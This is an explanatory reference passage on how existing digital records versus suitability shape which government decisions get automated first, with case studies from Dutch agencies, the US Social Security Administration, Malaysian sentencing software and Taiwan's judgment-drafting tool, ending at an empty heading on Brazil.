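# How prior digitization decides which institutional decisions get automated first

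## What does it mean to say that records decide what gets automated?

Prior digitization is one proposed explanation for the order in which public institutions automate decisions. Under this explanation, institutions began with decisions whose information was already in a computer, whether or not those decisions suited a machine. Another natural guess is that they began with the decisions machines handle best. Tax offices, benefit agencies, courts and police forces make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, and since the 1960s they have given part of this work to computers. In some offices software now issues nearly every decision, while in others a person still hears each case.

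When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth, and the population register passes the child's details to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays child benefit. The agency's system prepares an application, which the parents check. A computer then decides most cases, 77% in 2014 according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). The relevant facts, such as the date of birth, are in a database before the parents ask for anything.

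In the 1980s, a Dutch driver who was caught speeding and refused to pay went before a judge if the public prosecutor pursued the case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) lists the questions that were open in such a case: whether the driver had a reason to speed, had done it before, or had put anyone in danger. A register could hold the earlier offences, but the reason for speeding had to come from the driver.

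### Records and degrees of automation

Digitization means turning the information used in a decision into records that a computer can store and process. The form of these records matters as much as their existence. Structured data are records held in fixed fields, such as a date of birth, a blood pressure reading or an offence code, and ordinary software can compare them, add them up or look them up directly. Unstructured records, such as case notes, scanned letters and audio files of hearings, have no fixed fields. A benefit office that scans its letters has digitized them in one sense, but a program that expects a number in an income field cannot read an applicant's income from the scan.

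Automation means handing part or all of a decision to software. The software may only sort cases. For example, the Dutch tax authority's fraud-risk rules set aside about a tenth of roughly 11 million returns a year for an official to review. It may check a person's statement against other records, such as a declared income against the wages an employer reported. It may draft the letter or the reasons that an official then signs. Or it may make the decision itself, with no official looking at the case unless the citizen objects.

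These degrees matter because the date of automation depends on which one a historian counts. In the 1960s the Dutch office for student grants used its first computers to store students' details and print the officers' decisions. By the early 1980s the officers mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986 the computer decided, and a person read the file only if the student lodged an objection. Whether grants were automated before or after some other decision can therefore depend on which of three dates is used, spread over about twenty years. Officials have had the same problem in regulation. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a review focused on local government in the United States, describes a New York City task force that spent its first months failing to agree on what an automated decision system was,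 with an Excel spreadsheet among the disputed items.

### What makes a decision suitable

Suitability is how well software can take over a decision, and four questions give a rough measure of it for any decision.

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish laws with clear if/then rules, which programmers can translate into a decision tree, from laws that only list the interests an official must weigh. A fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit is an example of the first kind, and an instruction to decide whether prosecution serves the public interest is an example of the second.

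Some decisions leave a record that lets someone check the outcome, such as the photograph behind a speeding fine. For many public decisions, the result people care about is rare, slow to appear or hard to separate from other causes. Levy and colleagues retell the case of analysts who modelled which New York fire stations the city could close. Deaths, injuries and property damage were too rare, and too dependent on things outside the fire department's control, to serve as the measure of success, so the analysts used response time, which lieutenants recorded with stopwatches. Response time was a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the result the institution cares about. It was a poor proxy because arriving early is not the same as putting out the fire, and because firefighters who disliked the project fudged the times.

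Errors differ in how much harm they do and whether the institution can undo them. An agency can refund a wrongly imposed fine but can't give back a month in prison. Whether an error can be undone also depends on the computer system. In the Dutch tax and benefit systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, one agency's decision becomes an input to the next agency's, and staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete the code that recorded it. They could only add a note that the code was wrong. An error that the law lets an official correct quickly may therefore remain in other agencies' files.

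Does the decision need a hearing, or knowledge of the person's circumstances? In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the standard work on front-line public employees, Lipsky gives the example of sentencing, where uniform sentences might reduce inequities but people also want the law to respond to each offender's circumstances.

Child benefit for a child born in the Netherlands scores well on all four questions. A prison sentence scores badly on at least the last two. Many decisions fall in between, and two careful people could score them differently. Whoever scores them should do so before looking up when agencies automated anything, because knowing the dates makes it too easy to score whatever was automated first as suitable.

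### A weak version and a strong version

The weak version of the claim is that automation requires usable records, which hardly anyone would dispute. Yeung (2023), in *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration*, writes that without digital data even the most sophisticated algorithm is "little more than a hollow shell". *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) lists missing datasets, fragmented data ownership, inconsistent or incomplete records and a lack of standard formats among the obstacles public bodies face. But listing these obstacles does not show that any of them stops a project, and some projects go ahead on bad data.

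The child benefit cases that the computer did not decide are more direct evidence. Civil servants decided the remaining 23%, some because the system had flagged a fraud risk, others because the case involved another country and the database lacked the necessary information. But Zouridis and colleagues say that people still handle cases such as a birth abroad often because the data are not available digitally, and sometimes because the law is too complicated or too expensive to turn into code. Only the first reason supports the weak version.

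The weak version is true in the sense that software needs records when it runs. But those records need not exist before the project starts, so institutions can automate decisions they have not already digitized. The New York analysts had no file of response times, so they handed out stopwatches to create one. In the Dutch student grants office, templates for the printed decisions forced the staff to define standard categories of case. Those categories determined which facts the office needed, and it could then standardize how it collected them, so the tidy records were partly a product of automation.

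In the strong version of the claim, the prior availability of records is a better predictor than suitability of which decisions an institution automates first, among those it could plausibly automate. Showing that records predict the order well is not enough to establish this, because suitability could still predict it better.

The evidence for comparing records with suitability comes from pairs of decisions on which the two conflict. Suppose an agency has ten candidate decisions, ranked once by the state of their records and once by their suitability. Ten decisions make 45 pairs, and suppose the two rankings agree on 35 of them. Records and suitability predict the same order for those 35 pairs, so any difference in how well they predict comes from the other ten. If the agency automated the better-recorded decision first in seven of those ten, records predicted the order correctly for four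 more pairs than suitability did. At five out of ten the two predict equally well, and below five the strong version is wrong for that agency.

Child benefit and income tax, the textbook successes, are therefore nearly useless as tests. Both have clear rules and excellent records, so either theory would predict that they were automated early. A catalogue of automated systems is nearly useless too, even if every system in it runs on data that the agency already held, because the weak version alone would predict that. A test of the strong version must also include decisions that nobody automated.

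Evidence for the claim would include an agency automating a decision with plentiful records, vague rules and an outcome nobody can check, while leaving a clear-cut decision on paper. The claim would also gain support if agencies that had computerized their files for an unrelated purpose, such as billing, automated earlier than similar agencies that had not. Evidence against the strong version would include agencies regularly paying to digitize files so that they could automate decisions well suited to automation, or good records lying unused for years until something else changed.

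Dutch traffic fines seem to be a case where roughly ten years of digital records were not enough to automate a decision. Bovens and Zouridis report that the police, the prosecutors and the central court payment office computerized their records from the end of the 1970s, but people still did the core work of judging each violation until the end of the 1980s. In 1990, a new law moved ordinary traffic offences out of criminal law and attached a fixed fine to each, and a large information system was introduced at the same time. Cameras photographed the licence plate, police staff entered the data, and a new collection agency sent out fines without any human decision.

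A defender of the strong version could reply that the old computer files lacked the circumstances that criminal law made relevant, so the records were incomplete until the law no longer required them. That is a fair description of what happened, but it erases the distinction between available records and clear rules. If "available records" means that every fact the rule requires is in a field, a legislature can make records available simply by narrowing the rule. To keep the two separate, one has to score the records by what was on file and in what form, without reference to the legal test. Scored that way, the traffic case goes against the strong version. It is only one case, though, and volume, law, money and political power could each explain an order of automation that neither records nor suitability explains.

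Dutch tax is a more ambiguous case. Zouridis and colleagues note that computers make almost all assessments of individuals, while officials with some discretion still handle part of the work on small and medium-sized businesses. This difference fits the records explanation, since employers' payroll software already reports individuals' wages, but it fits suitability just as well, since business taxation presumably leaves more to judgment.

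### Who has claimed what about order

The idea that records influence what gets automated draws on about forty years of writing on bureaucracy, but most of that writing does not contain the strong version of the idea.

Lipsky wrote about the discretion of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, whom he called street-level bureaucrats. He argued that their daily choices add up to the policy that citizens experience, and that their discretion persists because of the nature of the work. Situations are often too complicated for programmed formats, and the work calls for judgment about people. Discretion also helps workers' self-regard and leads clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being. His argument concerns whether the work is suited to discretion, and he allowed that some jobs involve little of it, such as traffic duty and gun permit applications.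 He did not forecast that software would reach such jobs first, though a reader could infer it.

Bovens and Zouridis describe how bureaucracies change once they have computers. A street-level bureaucracy, where officials handle whole cases and computers only store data, becomes a screen-level one, where officials work through fixed electronic forms and the computer assesses the case. It may then become a system-level bureaucracy, where nobody handles individual cases and system designers are the key people. Bovens and Zouridis address the order of automation only by implication, by naming the circumstances that favour the change: if/then law, a large number of cases, centralization, and a coalition of legal experts and system designers backed by efficiency-minded managers. Existing digital records are not among them. They also limit the account to large agencies that process thousands of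 cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. Zouridis and colleagues kept that limit in 2020 and made no claims about the police, social work, schools or courts, although they saw some of the same trends there.

Yeung uses "New Public Analytics" to name the spread of automated and data-driven tools through public administration from around 2010. Yeung counts existing records among the causes, because officials came to think they could put their administrative data to new uses. Other causes were austerity, sales efforts by technology and management consultants, and the wish to look innovative. Yeung considers the success of these technologies in commerce the most significant driver. These causes explain why governments turned to such tools at all, but not why they automated one decision before another.

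Levy and colleagues come closest to the strong version. They argue that the data governments collect or can obtain shape the kinds of problems they are willing and able to address, and they cite the philosopher Abraham Kaplan's remark that people tend to frame a problem so that solving it seems to require exactly what they already have. If that is right, an agency with twenty years of arrest data will tend to see its problem as one that arrest data can solve. But Levy and colleagues write that data "shape and reflect" the problems, so the influence can run in both directions, and their point is about which problems get attention. They do not rank decisions by date or compare how well records and suitability predict automation.

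## How do existing records make one decision cheaper to automate than another?

Levy and colleagues describe how data influence the problems an agency notices. Existing records also affect a project's cost and how soon its managers can show results. These effects are easier to trace because they appear in budgets and project histories. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, has the best-documented history. The SSA (2026) reports receiving about 2 million disability claims a year, each needing objective medical evidence.

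### What an agency saves when the records already exist

To automate a decision that is still on paper, an agency has to scan or type in the old files, settle what each field means and redesign its forms so that new cases arrive in the same format. These are fixed costs, which the agency pays once, however many cases the system handles afterwards. An agency that did this work years ago, perhaps just to keep track of its caseload, does not pay for it again. How much an agency still has to pay depends on the format of its records. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of AI in US federal agencies, reports that the Social Security Administration had medical records only as PDF files, and that applicants described their previous jobs in a free-form box, sometimes by hand. Before software could use either, someone would have had to extract the information, standardize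 it and check it.

Some data costs recur with every case. Collecting a claimant's medical records the traditional way takes weeks or months, while an electronic exchange could take minutes or seconds and save printing and postage, according to *TEFCA Government Benefits Determination Implementation Is Here*, a notice on the federal government's health-technology site. TEFCA is a national framework for exchanging health records.

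Existing records also supply labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases. In supervised learning, a program uses many labeled cases to work out which recorded facts tend to go with which outcome. A case system that logs "disabled" or "not disabled" for every claim produces such labels as a by-product, but they record what an official decided, which may have been wrong. To find out whether a judge gave a doctor's opinion the right weight, a lawyer who knows the field has to read the decision and mark it, and Engstrom and colleagues count this expense among the SSA's main obstacles. Records therefore make it cheap to predict what the agency would have decided, but predicting what it should have decided remains expensive because it needs this expert labeling. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, a history of the SSA's tools, that inconsistencies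 in past decisions may limit the performance of any model trained on them.

If past cases are already digitized, a team can test a tool before it has a budget by running it on last year's cases, whose outcomes it knows, without affecting any claimant. A team working from paper would have to enter the data first. This difference matters in government because a large project usually needs a business case that satisfies an investment board, and Glaze and colleagues say that many good ideas are hard to substantiate in advance. Even with digital records, agencies often make developers test on mock data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones. Mock data take time to obtain and may miss the complexity of free text.

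A case system also produces the figures that managers use to show success, because it records when each case arrived and closed. *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* (Ray and Sklar, 2019) describes how an SSA executive used such data in 2006. The executive took data from an old case-control system, divided the work of the SSA's highest appeal body into 12 types of case, and calculated how long each type took. The office then set numerical targets for its staff. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2017, completed cases rose from about 94 to about 161 per staff member. Ray and Sklar credit the targets, but the office also changed its case flow and training in that period, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the targets. A case system records every closed case, but a wrong decision is found only if someone appeals or an auditor checks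 the file.

Vendors benefit too, because a company whose product reads a common record format can sell it to the next agency with few changes. Similarly, TEFCA lets federal, state, local and tribal bodies use a shared exchange to get medical records when they check whether someone qualifies for a benefit, so none of them has to build its own. The evidence for commercial products is thinner, and the SSA's best-known tools came from its own employees. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) covers about 1,600 federal AI projects whose origins the agencies disclosed. Contractors took part in 72% of the deployed projects but only about half of those not yet deployed. Reuse of products could explain this difference, though Brookings suggests instead that agencies may struggle to scale up their own prototypes, or that newer projects may rely more on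 in-house staff.

### A worked example

The formula below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

gain = T × N × (s − e × L) − D

T is the number of years the system runs, N is the number of decisions a year, and s is the staff cost the system saves on each decision. The error rate e is the share of decisions that are wrong, and L is the average loss from a wrong one, so e × L is the average cost of errors per decision. D is the cost of obtaining usable data, which the agency pays once at the start. The formula leaves out the price of the software, on the assumption that it is the same for both decisions.

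Suppose an agency can automate only one of two decisions. Either system would run for 5 years, handle 100,000 cases a year and save $20 per case, and each wrong decision would cost $150. Decision A already has digital records, so its data would cost only $0.5 million, but it is poorly suited to software and 10% of the results would be wrong. Decision B has only paper records, so its data would cost $6 million, but its rules are clear and only 2% of the results would be wrong.

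For A, errors cost $15 per decision, which leaves $5 of the $20 saving. Over 500,000 decisions that comes to $2.5 million, or $2.0 million after data costs. For B, errors cost $3 per decision, which leaves $17. That comes to $8.5 million, or $2.5 million after data costs, so B is the better choice.

If the errors fall on claimants and the agency's budget ignores them, the term e × L disappears. Both decisions then save $10 million and differ only in the cost of data. A appears to gain $9.5 million and B $4 million, although the full gain from B is still larger.

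| Gain in $ million | A, on record | B, data cost $6m | B, data cost $8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors counted | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors ignored | 9.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Starting with A, the recorded decision, is sometimes the better choice even when the agency counts every error. Choosing B avoids 40,000 wrong decisions over five years, which is worth $6 million. That is more than the extra $5.5 million B's data cost in the original example, but if B's data cost $8 million, the extra spending would be $7.5 million and A would be the better choice.

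An agency can make the wrong choice even if it counts some of the losses from errors. Appeals and refunds return some losses to its budget, but with the original numbers it would have to bear about 92% of all losses before B looked better. A short time horizon can also favor A. With errors fully counted, B earns $1.2 million a year more than A, so it needs about four and a half years to make up its extra data cost. A director who expects to leave after four years would choose A. After one year, A has broken even and B is $4.3 million behind, which helps explain why managers like projects they can pilot on existing data.

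The example assumes that the recorded decision is also the error-prone one. Where a decision has both good records and clear rules, as with Dutch child benefit, the agency doesn't have to choose which to put first. The formula also assigns the whole cost of digitizing B to one project, although the agency could use the files for other purposes later. L can be far larger than $150. Glaze and colleagues put the typical value of a successful SSA disability claim at around $270,000 in lifetime benefits, plus Medicare, the federal health insurance. If a system wrongly denied one claimant in 10,000 and nobody corrected the errors, the loss would average $27 per decision, more than the $20 saved.

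### How the SSA built its tools

US law defines disability as being unable to do any substantial gainful work because of a medical condition that will last at least a year or end in death. Officials work through five questions in order:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial work now?
2. Is the condition severe and long-lasting?
3. Is it as serious as one of roughly 200 listed conditions?
4. If not, can the claimant still do their previous work?
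5. Could they do any other work that exists in significant numbers, given their age, education and experience?

A state office decides each claim first. Claimants who lose can ask that office to reconsider, then go before an administrative law judge who works for the Social Security Administration, and finally appeal to the agency's Appeals Council.

Disability claims are decided through a clear sequence of questions, but they are poorly suited to automation. Glaze and colleagues say that many of the policies are open to interpretation and that the accuracy of a decision is hard to verify. Errors are serious, and the claimant has a right to a hearing. If suitability determined which decisions were automated first, disability claims should come late.

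The SSA nevertheless became the US agency with the most advanced AI tools for deciding individual cases, and Glaze and colleagues begin their explanation with its records. During the 1990s and 2000s, the agency introduced electronic case management and electronic folders holding digitized copies of the evidence. It did much of this long before anyone there considered AI, so it had already paid part of D in the formula. Engstrom and colleagues add that the SSA adopted electronic case management early compared with other agencies that hear cases. The federal office for Medicare appeals was still switching to it in 2020, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals had only recently had a new case system built.

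But the folders mostly held images, and the structured data came from another project. Before the mid-2000s, the Appeals Council's analysts described the problems in a judge's decision in free text, on various forms. Council members then used the five questions and the policies under them to draw up a decision tree, which ended in about 2,000 types of decision. Analysts worked through this tree using an electronic questionnaire in the Appeals Council Analysis Tool, which stored their answers in fields. Around the same time, the SSA gave the state offices a similar questionnaire. The Council also narrowed its definition of a good decision to one that was factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy.

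The SSA case does not cleanly separate the effect of records from the effect of clear rules because, as in the Dutch student grants office, the same effort standardized the decision and produced the data. The earlier case-management system gives some support to the records explanation, but the fields that the later tools relied on most came from people who had first made the rules more explicit.

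The Council's support staff worked in the Office of Appellate Operations, whose early requests for more staff failed. Its leaders stopped advertising their plans and freed up time by making existing employees more productive. They borrowed a data scientist from another part of the agency and, because they could hire only lawyers, looked for ones who knew statistics or programming. They asked for a small budget only after they had results and charts to show. Eventually about 6% of the staff worked on exploratory analysis, and legal experts did the slow work of labelling data.

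One early prototype used a clustering program to sort pending cases into small batches of similar cases, so that analysts could handle them one after another and spend less time looking up the law. The program changed the order of each analyst's cases but not who handled them, because the agency reads the law as forbidding units that specialize by type of case. It grouped cases by fields such as the claimant's age, condition and state, as a proxy for similar legal problems. It did not use the legal issues themselves, which were in the text of decisions, and Engstrom and colleagues report that some branch chiefs were hesitant for that reason. The SSA reported that processing time fell by 12% and that appeal judges returned 7.5% fewer cases to analysts. But it is unclear how the agency calculated these figures, and because use was voluntary, they overstate the gains if the keener analysts signed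 up.

A second model estimated how likely each person waiting for a hearing was to win benefits. It used naive Bayes, a method that learns how often each recorded fact goes with an award and combines the facts as if they were independent. Staff generally took the likely awards first, and the judges never saw the probabilities. The model flagged 10% of cases as likely awards, but the average rate of fully favourable decisions was only 2.5–3%. Even if the flagged cases had included every fully favourable decision, at least 70 of every 100 would have ended some other way. Engstrom and colleagues apply the 2.5–3% rate to all claims at the hearing level. That is hard to reconcile with their report that some judges grant benefits more than 90% of the time, so the rate may describe a narrower group of cases.

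SSA officials still found the model useful, perhaps because L in the formula was small for the person flagged. A wrong flag only moved that person's case up the queue, although others waited longer. Using a model with the same error rate to decide claims would have been indefensible.

The state offices have their own screening model for Quick Disability Determinations. It was trained on the application forms of millions of people and identifies claims that are very likely to succeed and for which medical evidence is easy to obtain. The agency therefore explicitly selects cases partly by the state of their records. Two people with the same illness may wait different lengths of time because one person's hospital sends files quickly. In 2010 the SSA let examiners grant these claims without consulting a medical expert but kept the consultation for denials, where errors hurt claimants most.

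The most ambitious tool is Insight, which Kurt Glaze, an SSA lawyer, proposed in 2015. Staff submit a written decision, and the software extracts its findings, looks up facts about the claimant in the case system, and checks for about 30 possible problems, which it marks with quality flags. For example, if a decision applies a rule for people of a certain age, Insight can compare the rule with the date of birth on file and flag a mismatch. Other flags mark a citation to a regulation that does not exist, or a claimant whose physical capacity does not match the requirements of a job the decision says they could do. Staff decide what to do about each flag.

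Insight depended on earlier records. The case system let developers find suitable groups of old decisions to label, and it held the birth dates and other facts that the checks needed. Standard templates put the findings in a predictable order, which made them easier to extract. But the job requirements came from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the government had last updated in the late 1990s and which lawyers and the SSA widely agree is out of date.

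In early 2017 the SSA gave Insight to some appeals staff for voluntary use. The agency found that the tool did not slow them down, and a large majority of users who answered a survey called its feedback accurate. These results helped persuade leaders to spend more. The SSA deployed Insight fully at the appeals level in late 2017 and at the hearing level in late 2018, at a cost of millions of dollars over several years.

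Glaze and colleagues also credit leadership in the appeals office. They call it a chief lesson and say that many of the key steps, including the capture of data, would not have happened without it. They say that the data systems, clearer policies and specialist staff gave the SSA an advantage but were "not necessary predicates" for every kind of AI, since an agency can run many pilots while it modernizes its computers. This is evidence against existing records being indispensable, but they could still make some projects cheaper. Two of the four authors took part in the work they describe. Gerald Ray helped to lead the appeals office and Glaze created Insight, so they know the history well and have reason to value the part that people like them played. No one has yet compared the SSA with an agency that had similar leaders and poor records.

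Formal evaluation was also limited. Internal SSA studies linked Insight to better work and faster processing. When the agency's inspector general surveyed users, 80% found the flags accurate, but only 30% thought the tool had improved processing time. The inspector general recommended that the SSA develop ways to measure whether Insight was achieving its goals.

### What the SSA runs in 2026

The Social Security Administration says it has used AI for more than 20 years, on a web page titled *Super intelligence at Social Security* after its current term for the technology. The agency's inventory (Social Security Administration, 2024) describes 14 tools. Eight are predictive models that pick out cases for staff to examine or fast-track. One of these does the same job as the early award model, and another flags beneficiaries whose health has probably improved. The remaining six of the 14 tools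 process text or images, and include Insight and programs that find duplicate documents or read handwriting and pay stubs.

By 2025 the SSA's total had risen to 33 systems, nine of them high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tallies agencies' own reports. Brookings explains that agencies apply the high-impact label to AI that serves as the principal basis for an outcome. It counts 17 of the SSA's systems as support for services and benefits processing. In 2022 Glaze and colleagues wrote that human staff made every decision on the merits of a disability claim. The high-impact label does not show that this has changed, since the nine systems may be used for other work.

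The Social Security Administration has added tools that produce new records. In March 2025 it was completing the rollout of software that records hearings and uses generative AI to transcribe them. *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025) put the expected savings at about $5 million a year. A month later the agency introduced a general chatbot for employees. Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025) reported that the agency meant technology and AI to make up for cuts to its workforce, a motive unrelated to the state of its files.

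Medical evidence, on which a disability decision depends most, has been the slowest to become usable data. The Social Security Administration (SSA) began exchanging electronic medical records in 2009, according to its *Social Security Joins TEFCA Network to Improve Disability Decision Processing* (2026). Yet *Stuck in the fax age* (Raderman and Mansell, 2025) cites an inspector general's finding that nearly half of the medical documents for disability claims still came by mail or fax. The SSA's 2024 inventory includes IMAGEN, a tool meant to turn the text of medical records into data and to provide a basis for "machine-based decisional guidance". The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for replacing old technology, has backed that work, as its *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes. The SSA joined TEFCA in 2026, and by August an official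 said it could now get "complete, structured medical records" within seconds or minutes, according to *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026).

SSA developers worked first with fields in the case system, then with the text of standardized decisions, and only later with medical files. This is roughly the order in which the information became usable, as the records explanation predicts. But the SSA is also paying to turn medical files into data so that software can help with a decision, and even a high cost is small per decision when spread over 2 million claims a year.

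The agency's evidence of success still consists mostly of figures that a case system produces. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports that initial disability claims took 40 fewer days than in fiscal 2024, a 17% drop, and that the backlog shrank by 23%. Neither figure measures how many decisions were right. The SSA credits its "digital-first" strategy, although changes in staffing or the number of new claims could also have affected both figures.

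## Which court decisions were automated first, and why those?

Courts keep two kinds of records that software can use. Case-management systems hold fields such as the charge, the defendant's age and the sentence, while archives hold the full text of judgments. Courts built both for their own administration and later used them to recommend sentences in Malaysia, draft judgments in Taiwan and sort appeals in Brazil. In the United States, some judges see risk scores based on criminal histories before deciding whether to release a defendant. In all four countries, automation covers only these preparatory steps, and a person still makes the final decision.

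### Sentences for drug possession and rape in Malaysia

On 19 February 2020 a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, consulted a computer's recommendation before sentencing two defendants who had pleaded guilty, according to the technology site SoyaCincau (2020). Sarawak Information Systems, owned by the government of the neighbouring state of Sarawak, developed the software. It covered drug possession and rape in the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020).

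Malaysian courts began computerizing about ten years before they automated anything in sentencing, as the records explanation would lead one to expect. They began to introduce electronic filing and case management in 2009, after a failed attempt in 2002, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). The purpose was to handle files and queues faster, and none of the original systems used AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) reports that the developers later built the sentencing tool on details from the case-management system, using cases from 2014 to 2019. But the electronic system was a national programme, and courts in Peninsular Malaysia, where the capital is, started using a sentencing tool 17 months after Sabah did, so something other than records must have made the two eastern states go first.

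The magistrate enters facts about the case, and the software compares them with past cases and recommends a sentence. Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* lists the inputs as employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists the offender's prior criminal record instead of past acquittals, which makes more sense because prior convictions normally affect a sentence and acquittals should not. In drug cases the magistrate also enters the weight of the drug.

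In the first case, which Daud describes in detail, the defendant had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The software recommended ten months in prison with a calculated probability of 54.31%, which presumably means that slightly more than half of the comparable evidence pointed to that sentence. The magistrate imposed 12 months because drug cases were very common in the area. The defence had objected that using the software violated the constitution. On appeal, the High Court cut the sentence to six months without giving a reason or addressing the constitutional objection. If the courts add that case to the database, later recommendations will reflect the six-month sentence but not the High Court's reason for it.

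Liew writes that the courts started with these two offences because of the "vast amount of data available". That wording is Liew's, not a quotation from Abang Iskandar, the chief judge Liew interviewed. Sanghvi, See and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia*, also say that these offences had the richest dataset, but they take this from press coverage, so it may not be independent confirmation. The judges gave other reasons for wanting a sentencing tool. In 2020 the chief judge at the time, David Wong, wanted more consistent sentences. Abang Iskandar repeated that aim and added that reading the past decisions lawyers submit takes at least an hour. These reasons don't explain why rape came first, unless judges' sentences for rape varied more than their sentences for other crimes.

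Sentencing for rape does badly on all four questions about suitability. The law leaves the judge to weigh the circumstances within a range of sentences, so there is no fixed rule to program. The archive shows which sentence each earlier judge chose but not whether it was right. An offender who serves too long can't get the time back. The decision also depends heavily on what happened to the particular victim, which the tool records crudely. Sanghvi and colleagues point out that it records psychological distress only as "yes" or "no", so a victim who was badly shaken for a month and one who can no longer leave the house get the same entry. Sentencing for drug possession is somewhat more suitable, because the weight of the drug is a number and the facts are often undisputed, but a magistrate still has to choose within a range.

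If suitability had set the order, the courts would probably have begun with something like traffic offences. When peninsular courts started in July 2021, with eight road-transport offences among their first 20, Sabah and Sarawak had already been using the software for rape cases for more than a year. This suggests that records mattered more than suitability, but confirming it would require evidence that the traffic records in Sabah and Sarawak were worse than the rape records in 2020. An offence with a lot of data also usually has a lot of cases, so it is hard to tell whether drug possession was chosen for its dataset or its workload. Rape is the more informative of the two offences, since courts presumably hear far fewer rape cases than drug cases.

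Judges followed the software's recommendations in a third of the cases that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank, analysed from the two states, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia*. Some judges reduced the suggested sentence because of mitigating factors, and others increased it because they thought it too weak a deterrent. The institute also considered five years of training data rather limited compared with the databases used for similar tools elsewhere. Sarawak Information Systems had removed race from the variables, which the institute called valuable but not enough to make the system perfect. The variables still included nationality and occupation, either of which can partly stand in for race.

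The one-third figure may understate the software's influence, because a judge who changes a recommended ten-month sentence by two months has still started from the recommendation. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah whose client received the recommended sentence for a minor drug offence, told BusinessLIVE that the tool "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept it without question. Ismail thought the sentence was too harsh and appealed, but said many lawyers would not.

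By November 2021, Liew reports, Sabah had narrowed its use of the tool to drug possession and Sarawak to rape and sexual assault. Sanghvi and colleagues describe a plan to expand its use on the peninsula, starting with 20 offences in July 2021, adding 30 more from August, and finally covering the offences recorded in the courts' electronic system. The last stage therefore selected offences by whether they were in that system. The tool based its recommendations on the peninsula on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak. In one Kuala Lumpur assault case, it recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800.

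The Malaysian Bar said it had received no guidelines and no chance to comment before the Kuala Lumpur courts began using AI sentencing tools. Four years later the tools were still spreading gradually across Peninsular Malaysia, according to the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), which announced a study of judges' and magistrates' views on them. Appeal courts have not ruled against their use. In 2025 a High Court judge in Sabah upheld the ten-month sentence that the software had recommended for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, and found that the magistrate had applied the right principles.

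### Draft judgments in Taiwan

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, instead chose its first types of case for their simplicity. It commissioned Chunghwa Telecom, a large telephone company, to develop a program that drafts judgments, and the developers trained a language model on rulings from 1996 to 2021. According to *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a November 2023 account by the law firm Winkler Partners, the Judicial Yuan first limited the program to drink-driving and assisting fraud because these cases have fairly simple facts and only one charge.

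The judge decides the main questions before the program writes anything. According to Wu and Chung's *Courts to trial AI to draft rulings*, the judge enters whether the defendant is guilty, whether the defendant confessed, and which legal provisions apply. The program then drafts the verdict, facts, reasons and citations, and the judge can edit the draft or file it as it stands. The sentence is less clearly the judge's own work, because the program estimates it from earlier cases. A busy judge who accepts the draft therefore also accepts a sentence based on what other judges did, much as in Malaysia.

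An archive of 25 years of rulings presumably covers every common crime, so the existence of records can't explain why the Judicial Yuan picked drink-driving and assisting fraud. Drink-driving suits a drafting program well because the law compares a breath-test reading with a limit, and many cases closely resemble each other. Assisting fraud fits the description "simple facts" less well, because guilt can depend on what the helper knew about the fraud.

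Case volume is the main alternative explanation to suitability here. Prosecutors brought 40,800 drink-driving cases in 2020 and 29,802 in 2021, which Winkler Partners put at 21.4% and 17.9% of criminal cases. Wu and Chung's anonymous source put the share at about a quarter of judges' cases, and said that the monthly load per criminal judge had risen from 56.1 in 2013 to 59.67 in 2022. That is an increase of only about 6%, but a program that shortens the writing of about a fifth of judgments would be attractive even if caseloads were not rising. Common cases also give a language model more examples to learn from. Drink-driving cases are simple, frequent and well documented, so, like Dutch child benefit, they are of almost no use for working out which of these traits led to automation.

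Still, Taiwan's choice contrasts with Malaysia's. Both court systems had several years of digital cases and could have started almost anywhere. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan passed over more serious crimes, for which it also held judgments, and chose cases that many lawyers would call routine. If digital records always dominated the choice, a court with a quarter-century of searchable judgments would have had little reason to be so cautious.

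Some legislators still feared the program would be a "guilty judgment generator", and members of the public objected that many past judgments were wrong and would teach it to repeat the mistakes. The Judicial Yuan answered that judges would still determine the facts and make the final decision. But it postponed the trial from September to November 2023, limited it to two district courts, Shilin and Tainan, and dropped the offence of assisting fraud. When Winkler Partners described the system on 1 November 2023, no court had yet applied it to a real case. The Judicial Yuan expected to add drug offences, compensation for traffic accidents and debt settlement later. These are also high-volume matters, and drug offences, at least, are less simple than drink-driving.

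### Electronic files and AI projects in Brazil

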